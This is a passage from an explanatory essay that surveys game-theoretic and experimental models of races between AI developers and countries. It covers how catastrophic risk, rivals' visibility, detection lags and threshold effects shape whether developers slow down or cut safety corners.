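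Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change the incentive to win in this example. Winning is now worth −1,415 and losing −1,500, so the difference is still 85. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about when to deploy AGI. Every player's payoff includes the shared loss, so it cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting, and a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone.

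The cancellation is exact only if a firm's own decision has no effect on the chance of disaster. Suppose that by joining the race the firm raises that chance from 15% to 16%. Its expected loss from this is 10 in the original example and 100 when the disaster is ten times worse, while an even chance of winning is worth about 42, so it races in the first case and stays out in the second. But a worse disaster gives a firm a stronger reason to win if it thinks it is more careful than its rivals, for example if it expects a 10% chance of disaster when it wins and 15% when a rival does. If each developer thinks it is the most careful, they could all reason this way.

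The model also explains why a company might ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the Harris School's article that such a request need not be public-spirited, because industry-wide rules would relieve the company of pressure to keep up. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. Extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, so a limit on computing power might do harm in a concentrated industry even if it would help in a crowded one.

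### The same race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to countries. Each of two countries chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Both suffer a shared loss, *c*, if either accelerates.

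A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and in a coordination game with the same structure as the assurance game in the earlier payoff table if the loss is larger. For example, suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the slower country wins a quarter of the time. The gain from accelerating alone is then 2, so a shared loss of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared loss of 3 produces a coordination game.

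Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases. Once one country accelerates, both face the full danger, so the other has no reason to hold back. This follows from the model's assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If it did add danger, a large enough risk could give one country reason to go slowly even while its rival raced.

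In a second version, the countries invest over repeated rounds, earning something from their existing AI, and AGI may arrive in any round. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is stable when it yields at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it must yield at least 1 more. Mutual care therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It is harder still if the faster country also earns more in the meantime, as a company with a better product normally would.

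### The value of one more month

RAND's model shows where the incentives switch, but it has only two speeds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows any speed and calculates how much faster developers go when they race. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

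In the model, danger comes from using a capable AI system and from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its findings continue to protect later systems. A slower developer therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at that level. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At racing speed, this value is 8.3%. If all three developers took a month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

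A common rule would set the same research share for all three developers, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Somebody wins the prize whatever the pace, so the only loss from another month is the delay to everyone's rewards. Gan puts this loss at 0.25% a month. The developers should therefore keep slowing down until the value of another month has fallen to 0.25%.

A developer that decides alone makes a different calculation:

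1. By slowing down, it reduces only the hazard from its own models, which is a third of the total. A month that is worth 8.3% to the group is worth about 2.8% to the developer.
2. It pays the same 0.25% for the later reward.
3. It also loses ground in the contest for the prize, which costs it another 2.5%.

A racing developer will therefore accept another month of delay only if its third of the benefit is at least 2.75%, which means the month must be worth at least 8.25% to the whole group. That threshold is 33 times as high as the one under a common rule. In general, developers under a common rule accept a month of delay when its value to the group is at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A racing developer accepts it only when that value is at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of developers, *κ* is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π*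 is the prize's share of the total value at stake.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
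| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The research shares under coordination look implausibly small, partly because of the assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months, so a long delay requires a drastic cut.

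The contest for the prize and each developer's failure to count all of the hazard it creates multiply each other's effect on the risk, so the share due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. In the table, removing only the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. If Gan leaves the contest in place and makes each developer count all of the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and coordination if he removes it first, 39% if he removes it second, and 65% on average.

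### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose the value of *κ* that makes three racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. The model's results are the figures it produces when conditions change, such as the 69 months and 5.8% under a common rule. He describes the exercise as an illustrative scenario, not an estimate of real risk.

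The direction of the main result is fairly robust. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. When he doubles the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months, a common rule extends the takeoff to 84 months and reduces the risk from 75% to about 4%. The results are more sensitive to the size of the prize. If the prize makes up a quarter of the value at stake instead of half, racing developers devote only 8% of their computing power to capability research, and the risk is 49%. If it makes up three quarters, they devote as much as the model allows, and the risk is 81%.

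The explanation for the race also changes with the level of risk. With a 25% risk at full speed, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, and developers' neglect of the harm to others accounts for more. Below about 12%, developers in the model would exceed the assumed speed even without a contest, because they want earlier rewards and neglect the harm to others. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. The survey questions were not about a full-speed takeoff, which he thinks is more dangerous than average, but a developer that shares the typical researcher's view may be racing for reasons that have little to do with beating its rivals.

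The most important assumption is that safety knowledge grows with time. In Gan's baseline, half of the usual learning would continue even if safety research had no computing power. If there were no learning, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Anyone who doubts that safety research will make much progress before more capable models exist has reason to expect less from a slowdown than Gan does.

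The public would not necessarily choose the common rule, which maximises the developers' final payoffs and ignores the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone else. The rule also leaves out the revenue that developers earn during takeoff, which makes almost six years of near-standstill look easier than it would be. The version that allows only 12 months of delay seems more realistic, but it still leaves a 47% risk in the baseline.

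### What happens when one developer slows down

Suppose one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would require. The other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction if all three made the same cut. That developer's models now add very little danger, but the other two developers' models add almost as much as before.

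The rivals respond weakly because the first developer's retreat has two opposite effects on them. They are now in a two-way contest, where a month's lead wins a larger share of the prize, but each is also more likely to win and so has more to lose in a disaster. The second effect is slightly larger, so by Gan's formula the value they require from a month of delay falls only from about 8.3% to about 7.5%.

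Rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is large enough. It must be more than three times what each developer would have without winning if there are three developers, and more than fifteen times if there are five. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary for three developers, so a tiny act of restraint there has no effect on the others.

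Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to the Harris School's article, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Part of the disagreement comes from what the restrained firm does with the resources it saves. In their model, it spends them on safety, so it becomes safer as well as slower. Gan's restrained developer keeps its safety spending at 5% and gives the rest to customers, so it gains only time.

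Another difference is that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare a commitment with an unrestricted race, while Gan compares it with a rule that binds everyone. A fall from 75% to 57% is clearly better than an unrestricted race but falls short of what a binding rule would achieve. In both accounts, restraint by one company helps if rivals believe it will last. Gan doubts that a voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would last, because at that pace each developer would gain by speeding up again.

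### More safety work without a limit on speed

Gan also applies his model to the White House accord, which commits its signatories to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. To model a strong effect from the audits, he raises every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. Racing developers then increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, the most that the model allows, because better safety makes speed less dangerous. The risk falls to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the same safety spending and a common rule on speed.

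He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, which follows almost directly from his assumption that it affects only safety work. But in his model, raising safety research to 25% reduces the risk by 21 percentage points even though everyone speeds up, a larger reduction than one developer achieves by halting almost completely. The accord does not require such an increase, however, and the model cannot represent an auditor who catches a dangerous mistake.

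A more surprising remedy is for developers to publish all their capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so the developer would take into account the full hazard it added. Developers would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule. Sharing only safety findings would not have this effect, because the prize for being faster would remain. Gan presents complete publication as a theoretical benchmark. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some results secret, which would bring the contest back, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

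### Predictions

Racing models predict that developers will take more risks as the number of serious competitors rises. If one of the leading companies left the race or merged with another, the rest would be expected to test their AI models for longer before release or move computing power from capability research to safety. If they changed nothing, that would count against the prediction. A rise in the total danger would be weaker evidence for it, because an extra developer can add to the total even while each one slows down, as happens in a variant where Gan holds the danger from each developer's models fixed.

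Theories of racing also predict more caution when being first is worth less. The prize is smaller when customers can switch easily between AI models, and larger when there are long contracts and exclusive access to government work. If these theories are right, developers will spend less time on safety in markets where early customers tend to stay. The prediction fails if precautions in those markets are no weaker than in markets where customers move freely, after researchers account for differences in how dangerous the products are.

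A developer with a comfortable lead should take more precautions than one whose rival is about to catch up, and its testing should get shorter as the lead shrinks. This effect should be easiest to see where a small lead decides who wins. Learning more about rivals should make developers more careful if the gap turns out to be wide and less careful if it turns out to be narrow. If developers took the same precautions whether they were months ahead or level with a rival, the contest for first place would not be driving their speed.

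## Restraint that depends on what rivals do

In most racing models, each developer chooses its pace once, without knowing what the others have chosen. Real developers watch one another for years, and with each new AI system they can choose again between care and speed, based on what their rivals did last time. A developer that cuts corners may lead its rivals to do the same, and that prospect can keep it careful without a regulator or a contract.

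In the first version of the earlier payoff table, the prisoner's dilemma, both developers get 3 when both are careful and 1 when both are fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 5 and its careful rival gets 0. Suppose they play this game repeatedly, and each is careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast for ever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let *d* be the weight a developer puts on the next round relative to the present one. It is below 1 because developers prefer earlier profits and the game may end before the next round.

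A developer that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in the current round, a gain of 2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, and those losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. The losses at least match the gain when *d* is 0.5 or more. Two developers who give the next round at least half the weight of this one can therefore keep each other careful, although each would go fast if they played only once.

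This calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating immediately. If it stays hidden for *k* rounds, the cheater gains the extra 2 points in each of them, and care can be sustained only if *d* to the power *k* is at least 0.5.

| Rounds before the rival can respond | Lowest *d* that sustains care |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Suppose a round lasts a month and the contest has a 10% chance of ending for good each month. Then *d* can't be higher than 0.9, and a developer that can hide its cheating for seven months will gain from cheating.

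### Mistakes, endings and permanent leads

A grim trigger works badly when there are mistakes. Suppose that in one round in ten a false alarm makes a careful developer look fast. Cooperation then lasts ten rounds on average before both developers go fast forever. With *d* at 0.9, the value of starting careful falls from 30 points to about 20.5, while going fast from the beginning is worth 10.

Shorter retaliation does less damage, and Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop an error or a misreading from starting a spiral of distrust. With *d* at 0.9, two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating that the rival notices immediately, but retaliation has to last eight rounds if the cheating stays hidden for four. Developers who can't monitor each other well therefore have less room to forgive. Askell and colleagues also point out that a company may spend too little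 on safety unintentionally, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept to a vague agreement.

Cooperation can also fail when both developers know which round is the last. If it is the tenth, nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both go fast. Their behaviour in the ninth round then can't affect the tenth, so they go fast in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending avoids this, but *d* falls as the current round becomes more likely to be the last. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could make the contest resemble a game that developers play only once.

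Retaliation deters cheating even less if the cheat keeps what it gained. In the table, a cheat gets 1 in each round after its rival responds. If its head start permanently raises that payoff to 2, the lowest *d* that sustains care rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the head start raises the payoff to 3, retaliation leaves the cheat no worse off than before it cheated, and it will cheat however much it values the future.

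The victim must also be willing to carry out its threat. In the table it is willing, because going fast is the best reply to a fast rival. But if racing might destroy both companies, the victim could prefer to stay careful, and a rival that expected this would have little reason to fear the threat.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, replace the rounds with continuous time and make the danger depend on how far AI capability is ahead of safety. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than full speed. There is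 no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard, a continuing chance of a disaster that would end all their profits.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

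Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, two firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait immediately, race a little further before waiting, or never wait.

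Suppose both firms are at the threshold, *r* is 0.12 a year, *α* − *β* is 0.10, *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is a constant *λ* at any distance above the threshold. If both pace, profits grow by 0.05 a year without risk, so each dollar of current yearly profit is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.05), or about $14.30. If both race, profits grow by 0.10 a year, but the hazard has the same effect as adding *λ* to the discount rate, so each dollar is worth 1/(0.12 + *λ* − 0.10), or 1/(0.02 + *λ*). Pacing is therefore worth more when *λ* is above 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year.

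That comparison tells the firms which joint outcome they would prefer, but they may not reach it. Under a constant hazard, 0.05 is only the lower of two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's results, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, which doesn't depend on *β*. If *α* is 0.20 and *β* is 0.10, it is also 0.10. There are then three cases:

- Below 5% a year, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races alone faces the same risk as if both raced, because the leader alone sets the frontier, and it earns at least as much. If joint racing beats pacing, either firm can secure that payoff by itself.
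- From 5% to 10%, both patterns are stable. Each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race, much as in an assurance game.
- Above 10%, pacing is stable and racing isn't. A firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing to the safe speed for a while, even if its rival never slows down.

The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down against a racing rival gives up growth without getting the rival to slow down. Its slowdown also reduces the danger only until the rival catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example from the middle case, a leader with a small advantage slows to the safe speed if its rival will pace once they are level, and the slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival will race on, slowing down would earn the leader about 1.5% less than racing from the start, so it races.

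Between the cutoffs, a grim trigger can also sustain pacing, with permanent racing as the punishment. Faster safety progress keeps up better with AI, so the firms give up less growth by pacing. This makes pacing easier to sustain and lowers both cutoffs. If *g* is 0.8 instead of 0.5, they fall to 2% and 4%.

Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. With a hazard of 7% a year and the other numbers unchanged, two firms that are level with each other and already above the threshold will pause if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they race for ever, though they would have paced if they had started on the threshold. On this account, firms that would have kept an early agreement to slow down may not keep a later one.

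Cooperation between the firms also may not make the public as safe as possible. When *r* + *λ* is below *α*, as it is in this example for hazards under 8%, Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle case both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The model counts disaster only as lost profit, and companies that also cared about other people's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

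Two of the assumptions make restraint look easier than it probably is. The first is that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous their current models are. The second is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so neither firm can leave safety research to the other.

### Hidden models and the wish to stop second

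In the basic model, each firm sees its rival's capability at all times. But real companies train and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond. If the rival then races too, both move at full speed and the rival never catches up. The lag therefore combines two of the weaknesses of retaliation, late detection and a permanent advantage for the firm that raced first.

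How much lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. With the numbers used above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard a year above the threshold | Longest lag at which both firms still pace |
|---|---|
| 5.1% | about 3 months |
| 5.5% | about 17 months |
| 6% | about 3 years |
| 10% or more | any lag |

The exact limits depend on invented numbers, but they show that secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. A few months of hidden work can then undo it. If both firms expect racing to lead quickly to disaster, neither wants to race, even in secret. Below 5%, no degree of openness makes permanent pacing stable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting evaluators embedded within them report on unreleased models.

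More openness does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studied firms that can't restart once they stop. Here the danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when the last firm stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the percentage gain in profit from another step is smaller than the chance of disaster it adds. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then want to stop too.

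If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the first firm to stop falls behind while the other keeps racing and the danger continues. With a long enough average delay, racing until disaster strikes becomes stable for both firms. A shorter delay rules this out, but each firm would like to stop second, so it waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. Both then go further than they would have with immediate news.

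In the same paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that suspects its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race forever. If trust is high, endless racing between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in detection can make matters worse, because it reduces the downside of waiting for proof and a firm no longer wants to stop first. Even faster detection restores the early stop. An inspection scheme that reports every few months might therefore encourage developers to wait for one another, while one that reports within days would let them stop together.

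### Trust as a forecast of the rival's reply

The earlier payoff table matched Askell and colleagues' five factors for cooperation to particular numbers. One factor, trust, needs to change when developers can respond to each other. In a single round, trust is the probability that the rival will be careful. Over several rounds, Askell and colleagues split it into the probability that the rival will be careful if the developer is careful and the probability that the rival will be fast if the developer is fast.

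Suppose the rival sees a developer's choice and matches it with probability *m*. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is then 3*m* for being careful and 5(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 5 − 4*m*, for being fast. Being careful is the better choice when *m* is above five-sevenths, or about 71%. A rival that is always careful gives the developer no reason to be careful too, because the developer can exploit it without consequence. Developers who want restraint from others should make it clear that they will return it and that they will notice if it is missing.

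OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates three of the other four factors with examples from older industries. A manufacturer of USB connectors has little to gain by departing from the standard, because its connectors would not fit most devices. Electronics makers had to use lead-free solder to sell in Europe, so a firm that complied lost nothing there to a competitor that didn't. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up a body to evaluate one another's plants, because a failure at one plant would hurt every operator.

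The nuclear example is the closest to AI. Unlike the maker of a non-standard connector, a developer that departs from a safety standard can still sell its model, and may get to market sooner. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to weaken several factors at once, because a small lead becomes more valuable and each developer becomes less confident that the others will hold back.

### When developers copy whoever is winning

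Developers may imitate competitors who are doing well instead of calculating any of this. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. A hundred simulated developers race in pairs, earning a small amount each round and a large prize for finishing first. Safe development costs extra and moves a developer forward one step per round. Unsafe development moves it *s* steps, but the developer may lose everything at the end, with a probability that rises to *p* if it was unsafe throughout.

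Some developers in the model are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. In a short race, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Developers who are all unsafe win the prize *s* times as quickly but lose it with probability *p*, so they do better than safe ones if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. If *s* is 1.5, this threshold is 33%.

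Imitation favours unsafe development well beyond this point. Two developers of the same type share the prize, but an unsafe developer takes all of it from a safe one. If half the population is safe, unsafe developers therefore win three times as much as safe ones, before counting setbacks. Safety spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% at the same speed. Between 33% and 78%, imitation spreads unsafe development even though all the developers would do better if they were all safe.

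Conditional safety does not move that boundary in a short race. A conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind an unsafe opponent in the first round, and copying the opponent after that only maintains the gap. In long races, where the prize is far off and steady earnings matter more, safe and conditionally safe developers usually outperform unsafe ones. Of the two, conditional safety is more effective when outsiders rarely detect unsafe work, but always being safe is better when they often do, presumably because a developer that copies unsafe behaviour gets caught too.

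Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle range of risk, and that at lower risk, requiring developers to be safe would reduce welfare. But they measure welfare as the average payoff to the developers. When they let a setback spread, it affects the other participants in the race, not the public.

### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a similar race on human players. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. Each player acted as a company racing against one other. In each round, a safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and also earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20%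 chance of being the last.

The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. The risk was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The last two columns below give the average earnings, calculated from these rules, for a race of the expected length, nine rounds.

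| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

More than half of the choices were unsafe, even where two unsafe players could expect to lose almost everything. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and its players were somewhat less safe than the others. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate lottery did not predict how they raced.

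The maximum risk may have mattered so little partly because, under the rules, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a ninth of it. At the 90% maximum, a player who makes one unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe wins the race with a 10% risk of a setback, and expects about 99 points instead of 59. Players are therefore tempted to cheat a little and hope that the rival does not do the same.

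Players often matched a rival's unsafe choice. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just made one. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less consistent. If both players had been safe in the previous round, a player who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when Domingos and Han also accounted for each player's first choice. In a simpler regression, the effect was weak and in the opposite direction. These analyses were exploratory. In their preplanned regression, the effects of the opponent's last move and of position both fell just short of significance.

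The players had better information than AI developers do. After every round they saw their opponent's choice, progress and accumulated risk, but they couldn't talk or make promises. Seeing what their opponent did right away was not enough to keep most of them safe.

Only the winner bore the risk in this experiment, but experiments on climate change have made players share it. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. Each group had to collect €120 over ten rounds. If it failed, its members faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Half of the groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. A player who paid a fair share towards the target kept €20, while a player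 in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4 at a 90% chance of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Groups therefore rarely reached the target unless paying a fair share clearly left players with more money than paying nothing.

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) examined what happens when players don't know exactly how much they must contribute to avert a disaster. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster, even when its cost was uncertain. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed because no player could tell whether its own contribution would make the difference. This is a serious problem for the pacing model, in which both firms know the limit they must not cross. Developers who agree that disaster is possible may still fail to hold back if they can't agree on where the danger begins.

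Experiments with students and online volunteers playing for a few pounds can't establish how often a company would cut corners to protect billions in revenue. Companies have lawyers, boards and months to decide, and they can negotiate. The experiments are better for testing whether a given set of rules is enough to produce a behaviour. If people race even when they can see everything and lose by racing, then visibility and self-interest don't guarantee restraint. Small-stakes games can't establish whether companies would race less than the participants, because they calculate more carefully, or more, because the executives who choose to race don't bear the full loss.

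### Predictions

If restraint depends on what rivals do, developers would respond to one another's visible choices. A developer would shorten its safety tests if it learned that a rival had done so, and would be more willing to hold back if it saw a rival holding back. The theory would be wrong if developers kept up restraint that put them at a disadvantage, with no other reward, long after a rival had openly abandoned it. It would also be wrong if developers' precautions changed with no connection to what they knew about their rivals.

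Agreements to slow down should last longer when developers can detect a breach quickly. They should break down sooner when developers keep powerful models in-house for many months, particularly if those models give them a lead that rivals can't close. The speed of detection should matter most among developers who think the danger is moderate, and little among those who think racing would soon be disastrous. It would count against the theory if, at similar levels of perceived danger, agreements between developers who hide their models for long periods lasted as long as agreements between developers who show each other their unreleased work.

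The pacing model predicts that the leader will slow down first and wait, while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up, then slows down too. The prediction fails if followers regularly slow down first, or if a leader's pause does not affect what they do after catching up. If a follower caught up and kept racing, the developers would not have reached the pacing outcome, though racing might still be a stable response to what each expected of the other.

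## Unequal positions and links between developers

In a group of more than two developers, the outcome also depends on who is willing to go first, who would follow, and whether the followers can see the first move. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes this by giving each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the disadvantages for that person.

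Suppose six developers are each deciding whether to let outside evaluators examine their unreleased models. The first will do it whatever the others do, the second will do it once one other has, and so on up to the sixth, which waits for all the others. The first developer's decision brings in the second, then the third, until all six let the evaluators in. Now suppose the second developer waits for two others instead of one. The first still goes ahead, but no one follows because each of the others is waiting for at least two.

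| Thresholds of the six developers | Average threshold | Developers that join |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row adapts an example from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). The six developers in that row are on average the most willing of the three groups, but none of them will act first.

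Granovetter's own example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. Everyone in this crowd riots, but if the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, only the person with threshold 0 does. He remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the crowds differ by only one person. Likewise, five companies that refuse to admit evaluators may be almost as willing to admit them as five that agree.

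The outcome therefore depends heavily on luck. If each of the six developers is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 5, all six join 36% of the time, nobody joins 33% of the time, and only one joins 13% of the time. The model suits developers whose payoffs are closer to those of the assurance game. It doesn't help with a true prisoner's dilemma, where a developer would stay out however many others had joined.

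### Who sees whom, and who leaves

Links between people can change these results. Granovetter imagined someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has, and who gives friends twice the weight of strangers. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, including 15 of the person's 20 friends, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. But links can also keep a riot from spreading. When Granovetter's colleagues added friendships to the crowd in which everyone would otherwise have rioted, the most common result was a single rioter.

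Hidden precautions cause a similar problem for developers. If the first of the six improves its internal monitoring and nobody outside can tell, the second developer's threshold of 1 is never met. The precaution then stays with the first developer, although it would have spread to all six if it had been visible.

Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups whose members sometimes act before their threshold is reached, or fail to act after it is. A small amount of this randomness made outcomes more predictable, not less as they had expected, because a chance move could carry a stalled group past the gap. In the second row of the table, for example, one of the two developers with a threshold of 2 might admit evaluators early because a large customer insisted, and the other four would then follow. But these effects were much stronger in large groups, so six developers have less reason to count on such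 a chance move.

Macy and Evtushenko also let people drop out. If the thresholds in the first row govern leaving as well as joining, the damage depends on who leaves. The most reluctant developer can leave without affecting the other five. If the second developer leaves for good, the others each find in turn that too few companies are still taking part, and they leave until only the first remains.

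### When each contribution makes the next worth more

Granovetter took people's preferences as given. Critical mass theory, which the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver developed with colleagues in the 1980s, holds that a person's willingness to contribute depends partly on how much one more contribution would add. *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) illustrates this with residents who phone city hall about a pothole. Returns decelerate in a middle-class area, where the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, the third to 80%, and later calls add little. Returns accelerate in a poor area with no political influence, where 20 calls give only a 1% chance and 40 give 10%, but 60 give 90%.

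Suppose four developers can each give up 1 point to take a precaution. The invented numbers below are the benefit to every developer, including those that don't take part.

| Developers taking part | Benefit to each if returns decelerate | Benefit to each if returns accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With decelerating returns, one developer gains 0.8 by contributing alone. A second would give up 1 to add 0.8 to its own benefit, so it free rides, although the group would do best with three contributors. With accelerating returns, the first developer to contribute would lose 0.9, so nobody wants to start. But if three already contribute, the fourth gains by joining, and none of the four then gains by leaving.

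Shared findings probably have decelerating returns, because the first good test for a danger will usually reveal more than the fifth. Restraint probably has accelerating returns if a single hold-out can still cause a disaster. Gan's racing model mildly supports this, because one of the three developers cutting back alone achieved somewhat less than a third of what all three achieved by cutting back together.

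Accelerating and decelerating returns need different remedies. When returns decelerate, each contribution adds less than the one before. Oliver and colleagues find that total contributions are then highest if the least interested members give first, because the most interested will still give when their contributions add less. A highly interested member can bring this about by promising to match what others give. For example, a developer that badly wanted a shared test suite could offer to match its rivals' spending on it.

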